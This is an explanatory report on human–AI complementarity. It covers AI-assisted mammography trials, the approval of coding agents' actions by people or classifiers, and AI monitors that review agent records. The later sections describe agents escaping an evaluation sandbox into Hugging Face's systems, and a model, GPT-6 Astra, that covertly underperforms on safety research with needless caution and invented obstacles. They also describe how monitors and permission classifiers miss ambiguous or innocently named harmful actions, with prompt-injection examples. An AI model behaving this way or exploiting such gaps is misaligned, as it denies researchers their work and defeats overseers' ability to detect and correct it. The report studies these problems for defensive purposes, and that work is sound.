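The higher hit rate is statistically significant (p = 0.031). There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Together with the hit rates, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next round would have found, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding the slow-growing cancers earlier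 may be valuable, but finding harmless ones exposes women to treatment they do not need.

MASAI found that radiologists got better results with AI than without it. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether radiologists improved on the AI's results. An earlier German study, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, used stored mammograms to compare a radiologist and AI together with AI alone. The AI dismissed clearly normal scans and helped the radiologist with the rest.

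| | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 2.4 |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | 2.6 |
| Cases divided between them | 89.8% | 94.4% | 2.9 |

This is complementarity in the strict sense, even though the program was weaker than the radiologists. If the errors were independent, the formula would allow a d′ of about 3.6, so the errors probably overlapped a good deal. Screening had originally detected the cancers in the test, so the hit rates leave out cancers that every reader missed.

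### Scans that nobody reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which software alone read some scans. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial applied this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women, so differences between groups of women could not affect the comparison.

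The software cleared 19,917 scans, which cut the reading workload by 63.6 per cent. The AI method still found more cancers, 228 against 198, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. It also recalled more women for further tests, 5.5 per cent against 4.8 per cent. This relative increase of 14.8 per cent exceeded the trial's 5 per cent margin, so the AI method failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

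About 220 extra recalls led to 30 extra cancers being found. With both methods, about 13 per cent of recalled women had cancer. If the readers had only become more lenient, that share should have fallen, so they had probably also become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Nearly all the gain came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, the workload fell by about as much, but detection and recalls hardly changed.

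Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI method missed. The software had cleared 11 of these scans, about one for every 1,800 it cleared. The researchers know about these 11 only because radiologists were reading every scan for the comparison. A hospital that adopted the method would not find such cancers until the women developed symptoms or came back for another screening. Elías-Cabot and colleagues therefore call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans would also help, but at the known rate, a sample of 2,000 might contain only one cancer.

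The trial could not measure interval cancers for each method because women received treatment if either method detected their cancer. It therefore cannot show how many cancers both methods missed.

Larger observational studies have also found that AI can increase detection without increasing recalls. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers and led to 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 cancers and 38.3 recalls without it. The scans came from 12 sites already using the system. Researchers did not assign women to AI at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that the analysis did not capture.

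### The same software as an adviser

American radiologists usually read mammograms alone. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a 2026 study by Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Radiologists there began using a version of the software from the Córdoba trial, but they still read every scan, using the AI's output as advice.

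| | Before AI (21,630 women) | With AI (24,520 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Neither change was statistically significant. The study found about 145 cancers before and 171 afterwards, too few to rule out a useful benefit. These counts are compatible with anything from a 16 per cent fall in the detection rate to a 30 per cent rise. The study also compared different years, and the women or the staff may have changed between them. The contrast with Córdoba is still useful because the software was so similar.

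The software sorted these women well. It classed 61 per cent of the scans as low risk, and these contained only 8 of the 171 cancers. In the 4 per cent that it classed as elevated risk, nearly one woman in ten had cancer. But the radiologists still recalled 8.5 per cent of the low-risk women. These recalls, about 1,280 in all, made up 40 per cent of the total and yielded at most 8 cancers. Clearing the low-risk scans unread would have avoided all of these recalls and more than half of the reading, but it would have missed the 8 cancers. Patients and doctors may reasonably refuse that trade, but it shows that the scores contained a lot of information that had little effect when radiologists received it as advice.

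People can also add something after the AI has flagged a scan. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which AI served as an additional reader and flagged 1,345 scans for another look. Senior radiologists recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. They dismissed over half of the flagged scans after looking at earlier mammograms, which the software did not take into account. As with the clinical histories in the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists contributed information that the software lacked.

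### Why dividing the cases can work when advice doesn't

An adviser leaves the person to decide, case by case, how much weight the advice deserves. A division of labour settles most of that in advance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, express the choice as a simple rule. Let x be the AI's estimated probability that a statement is true. If the estimates are well calibrated, accepting the AI's answer will be right with probability

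max(x, 1 − x)

Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The designer should automate the case when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and otherwise give it to the person. If x is 0.97, the AI will be right 97 per cent of the time, and a person who sometimes overrules it will probably do worse. If x is 0.55, a person who is right 70 per cent of the time does better than the AI. The designer doesn't need to know why people respond to the AI as they do, because V(x) already includes the effects of their biases and any loss of effort.

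The researchers estimated V(x) in a fact-checking experiment and used it to predict how five arrangements would perform with people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate. Withholding the estimate made no significant difference, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases.

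Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind. Their AI checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers and judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, while the majority vote of human raters was correct on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters scored 71.3 per cent and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving the raters just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated.

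Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when the raters also saw the AI's search results and selected evidence, without its verdict. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. People can examine evidence and still reach a different conclusion from the AI's. After the raters had improved with practice, however, even the evidence stopped helping.

Triage can also make the human part of the task easier. In the Córdoba trial, about 0.8 per cent of all the women had a cancer that at least one of the methods found, compared with 2.1 per cent of those whose scans went to radiologists in the AI arm. People miss fewer signals when signals are more common, which may partly explain why the AI method found more cancers. The trial did not test that explanation, and the radiologists could also see the AI's marks.

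Sorting cases by priority achieves little if nothing else changes. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, AI moved abnormal chest X-rays up the queue for radiologists, but the rest of the patient's path through the hospital stayed the same. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the prioritisation did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis.

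Dividing the work between people and a machine also requires a score that identifies the machine's likely errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions like those people face when checking AI systems, such as whether a plan is unsafe or an answer is deceptive. They chose sets of questions that AI often got wrong. The AI was right about 65.3 per cent of them, and groups of three human raters about 62.5 per cent. In 12.7 per cent of cases the people were right and the AI was wrong, so picking the right answer whenever the two disagreed would have scored 78 per cent.

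None of the practical methods came close to that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. The AI's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.7, which left many confident errors. People contributed even less when they had AI help. Of the questions the AI alone got wrong, groups of raters got 36.7 per cent right without help and 20.6 per cent right when they saw three possible answers from the AI.

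These raters were paid online workers, and specialists might have made more useful corrections or known better when they were right. But the result shows that people and machines can make quite different errors without anyone being able to use the difference to improve accuracy. Breast screening has an advantage because the software's risk score separates the scans so well that the low-scoring majority contains almost no cancers.

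The best division of cases between people and machines changes as machines improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran their fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and dividing the cases clearly beat full automation. They then estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent some cases to people, though far fewer, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. The Swedish and Spanish screening trials had no arm in which AI read every scan alone, so they cannot show how close AI alone comes to the best division in mammography.

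## Approving an AI agent's actions as it works

A coding agent is an AI system that programs by editing files and running commands on a computer. A single bad command can do a lot of damage, so agents have usually had to wait for a person's approval before doing anything risky. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting a second AI model give that approval. Anthropic also tested people and its model on the same dangerous commands.

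### Who answers the permission prompt

In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code shows the user a command and waits. The user can approve it, reject it or turn off further prompts for commands of that kind. Anthropic put the share of prompts that users approved at 93 per cent in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

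A high approval rate can be reasonable, because most commands are harmless. But reading the approval prompt may not be enough to spot a harmful one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Users would have to open the file to know what they were approving.

In auto mode, a classifier answers instead of the user:

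1. Reading and searching go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

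The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions in them (a prompt injection).

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval only to reach outside it. A model can review these requests instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 720 needed approval, and the reviewing model denied 7. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3, so people handled 3 requests instead of 720.

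By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, and the research company recorded each tester's answer. The classifier judged the same commands.

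People blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how many commands each blocked that the other did not, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

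If each command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, 943 commands would have been blocked, only 6 more than with the classifier alone. Blocking those 6 would have required people to keep answering nearly every approval prompt.

These results count against the idea that people catch what machines miss. The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too. For the two to be complementary, people would have to catch a larger share of the commands the classifier missed than of those it blocked.

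Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Psychologists find a similar decline in long monitoring tasks. But even fresh testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main problem, and shorter sessions would not have helped much.

Deference to the classifier cannot explain the misses either, since the testers did not see its verdict. Most would probably have recognised a clearly dangerous command if asked about it directly. But they were in the middle of a coding task, and nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless. They also had nothing of their own at risk. Developers working on their own projects might read prompts more carefully, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for them.

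### False alarms and unclear permission

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the August study gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers. A classifier that blocked nearly every command would also have caught more dangerous ones than the testers did.

Figures from other sources suggest that accounting for false alarms would not reverse the result. In real use, people reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests. If the testers had rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8. The March post reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Combined with the 89 per cent hit rate, that gives a d′ of about 3.9. To match that d′, a person who blocks 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands could wrongly block only about one harmless command in three million. The calculation mixes different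 tests and versions of the classifier, but those differences could not easily explain so large a gap.

The classifier does much worse when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it in April on tasks that left the scope or risk of an action unclear. The table compares their results with Anthropic's.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
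|---|---|---|
| March: quick check alone, real actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| March: full classifier, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| March: full classifier, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| April: actions that reached the classifier on ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| August: dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |

On the ambiguous tasks, the classifier blocked about 30 per cent of the actions it should have stopped and 32 per cent of those it should have allowed, no better than guessing. Many other actions never reached it because the agent made the same changes by editing project files. Counting those, the system missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. The test was deliberately difficult, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but the results show how much the 89 per cent figure depends on the danger being clear.

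The March post's 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier might take that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

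Here a person has an advantage because the user knows what the request meant, much like knowing about the professor's broken leg. People do sometimes use this knowledge, since some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action. However, Ji and colleagues did not give people the ambiguous tasks, so their results do not show how much better a user would do.

People and classifiers may also both miss harmful commands that look harmless. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent evidence of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He imagines instructions that tell an agent to run an innocently named program before testing some code. If the program secretly sends data to an attacker, the command gives little sign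 of this to either the classifier or a person reading it.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use during May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

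Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This fits the tester study, but the gap could be due to differences in the kinds of sessions run in each mode.

The percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves serious harm in each mode. If the safety system flags 16 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 42 in auto mode, the shares are about 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, although neither mode is safer. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode.

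Users also chose their own mode. Those working on production systems may have preferred manual approval because mistakes there are more serious, and their sessions would then contain more production-level harm regardless of who approved the commands. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Auto mode sessions may also have run longer, giving more opportunity for harm, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Without random assignment, it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

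Even with manual approval, some actions can run without anyone looking at them first. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The tester study does not contradict this advice, because someone checking a single change to a live database expects that it could be dangerous, unlike a tester answering one of many prompts while doing other work. The extra check also adds little work when such changes are few, and an 11 per cent miss rate is hard to accept where one mistake could stop a business. Still, the advice depends on reviewers being careful, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many dangerous changes careful reviewers catch.

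### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

One possible reason users object to plans more often than to single actions is that a plan covers more actions. If users objected to 3 per cent of actions, whether shown alone or in a plan, they would object to at least one action in a plan of n steps with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39 per cent at about 16 steps. The number of steps could therefore account for the whole difference, even if users were no more attentive when reviewing plans.

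But the two decisions also require different judgements. Users approving a command have to judge whether it is safe, which may take technical knowledge and some investigation, while users approving a plan have to judge whether it is what they want, which they know best. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65 per cent said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

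So the kind of question probably matters as well as the number of actions, though neither source separates their effects. Many users who reject a plan may just want a different approach, so a 39 per cent rejection rate does not show that users would notice a harmful step hidden in a plan.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment that people can review single actions better when the prompt includes more information. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The file and the recipient both look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing about the earlier step.

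Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different display. The d′ values below are calculated from the study's results.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
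| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |

Part of the improvement came from people blocking requests more readily, and the rest came from their telling safe and unsafe requests apart better. If they had become no better at telling them apart, the same rise in false alarms would have increased the share of unsafe requests blocked from 45 to about 57 per cent. The difference between the last two displays is uncertain because the groups were small.

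The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the fuller prompt, which spelled out the consequence. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take almost two hours, so people can give this much attention to a few important decisions but not to every command.

An agent can ask the user fewer questions by seeking approval for its plan instead of each step, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that already do this. But plan approval can't catch an action the agent adds later, perhaps because of instructions planted in a web page. It makes more sense for the user to review the plan and a classifier to check each step.

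### How often supervisors notice an agent's mistakes

People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software workers, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

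These conditions were easier because more than a third of the actions were unrequested, each prompt explained its action in plain language, and participants had no other work to do. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, so approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake.

A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had sent for human approval, including all seven unrequested ones. The group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, so people were the weaker of the two checks, as in the tester study. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

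Supervisors also miss errors in an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 of these tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking how confident they were would not have exposed most of the misses.

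An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, but the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

A better display may not make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that used a web browser. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

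### Taking over a customer's chat

In customer service, a person supervising an AI agent live can take over its work as well as stop it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. In the experiment, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard enquiries, while they answered other customers themselves. The other workers handled all their chats without the agent.

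For the enquiries the agent could handle, chats were 16.8 per cent shorter in the group with AI, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem did not change significantly.

An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in a supervisor when it detected a problem. Supervisors could also step in on their own. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone.

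| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customers who returned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

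Human help worked well for technical problems. The chats took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled everything. Human help worked badly once the algorithm had detected an upset customer. These interventions tended to come late in the chat, and the workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier, with better results.

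Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters, which is plausible, but the experiment did not randomize the timing. The algorithm selected chats in which the customer was already angry, whereas the matched chats included many customers who never became angry. Some of the drop in ratings therefore reflects this selection rather than the supervisors' actions. Customers also gave low ratings when nobody stepped in, even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem, so they may just have disliked dealing with the agent.

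Supervisors started 1,362 of the 7,195 interventions, or 19 per cent, before the algorithm raised an alarm. This is some evidence that people notice trouble an automatic monitor has not yet detected. The figure doesn't give their hit rate, because the algorithm might have flagged some of those chats a minute later, and the agent might have resolved others without help.

The clearest benefit was in the chats that the AI agent took no part in. With fewer routine enquiries to answer, the supervising workers switched away from these customers less often. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.09 points, and the chats became 1.8 per cent shorter.

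## Reviewing records of AI behaviour

A permission prompt covers one action, and someone has to answer it before the agent can continue. Most of what agents do doesn't trigger a prompt, but it leaves a record of the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, and each command and its result. Reading the whole record can expose misbehaviour that no single action would reveal, though often too late to prevent it. There are far too many records for people to read, so AI developers have other AI models read them first.

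### From millions of records to a few alerts

Usually, an AI monitor reads each record, scores how serious any misbehaviour is, and escalates the worst cases to people. In March 2026, OpenAI described using such a system on its employees' coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read all of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and people received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Tens of millions of records produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one for every 10,000 records. It would take about 800 people a year to read ten million records at ten minutes each.

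In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. By November, the company had expanded its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

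OpenAI published a fuller account in October. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes it, a record can now pass through four stages before a person sees it:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. Their threshold is lenient, so they raise many false alarms.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception or unauthorised actions.
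3. An AI investigator reconstructs what happened in the cases the reviewer flags. It can read more of the agent's history and run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigator compares the record with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person.

The AI reviewer checks the most advanced training runs and employees' coding agents without probes screening them first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that an earlier version of this monitoring, in August, added about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it monitored. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes that take little compute before a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), but their systems look for misuse by users rather than misbehaviour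 by the AI.

OpenAI does not lower a model's training reward when a monitor flags it. A penalty could teach the model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it.

Triage usually keeps people from seeing the cases that the machine confidently misses. OpenAI partly deals with this by sending the AI reviewer a random 5 per cent of the records that the probes pass as harmless. If the probes wrongly passed 20 records showing a new kind of misbehaviour, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But because the reviewer is also an AI model, nobody would learn of misbehaviour that both it and the probes overlook.

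Outside OpenAI, the person who checks an alert may be the user. Monitoring of external customers does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the system supports it, the monitoring can pause the conversation and give the user information to review.

### Why agreement with employees is a weak test

OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had reported. The monitor raised too few alerts to have done this by flagging everything. The main weakness of this comparison is that employees can report only what they notice, and they are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

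Suppose 100 records contain misbehaviour, 40 of them obvious and 60 subtle. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 40 obvious cases and 6 subtle ones, so it catches everything the employees reported but misses 54 of the 100 cases. The double-observer formula used for whale calls would give an estimated total of 10 × 46 / 10 = 46, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the two observers miss cases independently, and here both tend to miss the subtle ones.

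A few months later, employees did notice behaviour that the monitors had missed. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes a November 2026 report by OpenAI on how its model GPT-6 Astra behaved when researchers used it for safety work. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

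IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the discovery to 20 August, when researchers complained that the model kept holding up their work. One had spent days on a project with Astra and made no progress, then moved quickly after switching to another model. The researchers knew roughly how long the work should take and could see a different model do it, which gave them evidence that no single record contained. Radiologists had a similar advantage when they could compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones.

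OpenAI then used pairs of programming tasks to confirm the problem. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but the names and comments in the code made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety versions and 16 per cent for the capabilities versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both.

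OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Whatever the motive, people caught behaviour that automated monitoring had missed. That advantage may last only until there are monitors for this behaviour, which OpenAI is now building.

Employees' reports are therefore more useful for finding new cases than for testing the monitor. In September, OpenAI set up a formal process for employees to flag possible misalignment, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

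### Misses and false alarms

A better test includes harmless records and misbehaviour that nobody reported. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. The samples came in pairs, one with misbehaviour and one without. They covered three kinds of misbehaviour: breaking safety rules or permissions, giving in to a misleading hint, and exploiting a loophole in the task instead of doing what it was meant to achieve ("specification gaming").

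Miss rates ranged from below 10 per cent to about 70 per cent. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (r = −0.54), so the models differed partly in how readily they flagged behaviour. But that correlation accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. Some models were worse than others on both measures, so they also differed in how well they could tell misbehaviour from harmless behaviour.

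The monitors missed safety and permission violations least often. When they had to quote evidence for a flag, they missed even fewer of these, but false alarms rose sharply. They often missed responses that followed a misleading hint, and asking for evidence helped little, perhaps because the hint's influence was spread through the reasoning and no single sentence revealed it. Results for specification gaming varied widely between models.

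Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a monitor. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour from 59 per cent to zero, with 3 per cent false alarms, but the same monitor missed 86 per cent of the specification gaming in programming tasks. Training on all three kinds of misbehaviour, with 153,581 examples, raised the miss rate on one set of specification-gaming samples from 49 per cent to 70 per cent. A larger model might generalise better, but these results show the risk of judging a monitor only on the kinds of misbehaviour its developers trained it to detect.

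People supplied much of the reference standard. For specification gaming, two experts reviewed each response independently, and Yang and colleagues kept it as an example only if both agreed it was gaming. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a monitor has to handle in real use.

Half of the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench contained misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is far rarer in ordinary use, so a monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate. OpenAI's March figures imply a false-alarm rate below about 0.01 per cent for moderate alerts, even if every alert was wrong. The benchmark's 1,505 harmless samples are too few to measure a rate that low. Yang and colleagues also tested mainly inexpensive models, so their results probably understate what a leading developer's best monitor can do.

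### Failures that users did not notice

AI judges can also look for failures in ordinary conversations without being given a list of failures to find. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain it, and group similar failures together.

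Some users said what had gone wrong. One asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and complained when it deleted entire rows. Other failures were less obvious. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a user's emotional plea for a gift card, although it had earlier advised against asking for money. The user did not object, but the judge identified a pattern common in romance scams. The judge had selected the conversation because the pleas made the user seem distressed, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

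Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but it misses most breaches. If mood worsened in 10 per cent of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 18 per cent of the breaches.

OpenAI tested the judges on a mix of real conversations and ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke failures. The judges scored severity from 0 to 7, and human experts provided the correct scores. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of the older models o3 and then o1. The newer models were also better at finding real failures without raising false alarms.

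As with the seismic analysts' bulletin, this test measures agreement with people, so if a judge catches something the experts missed, it is counted as a false alarm.

### A map of unusual behaviour

Someone looking for a new kind of misbehaviour cannot write a description of it for a monitor. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that looks instead for differences between groups of agents, such as several models doing the same tasks. It works in five steps:

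1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and why. It leaves out file names and other details of the project, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
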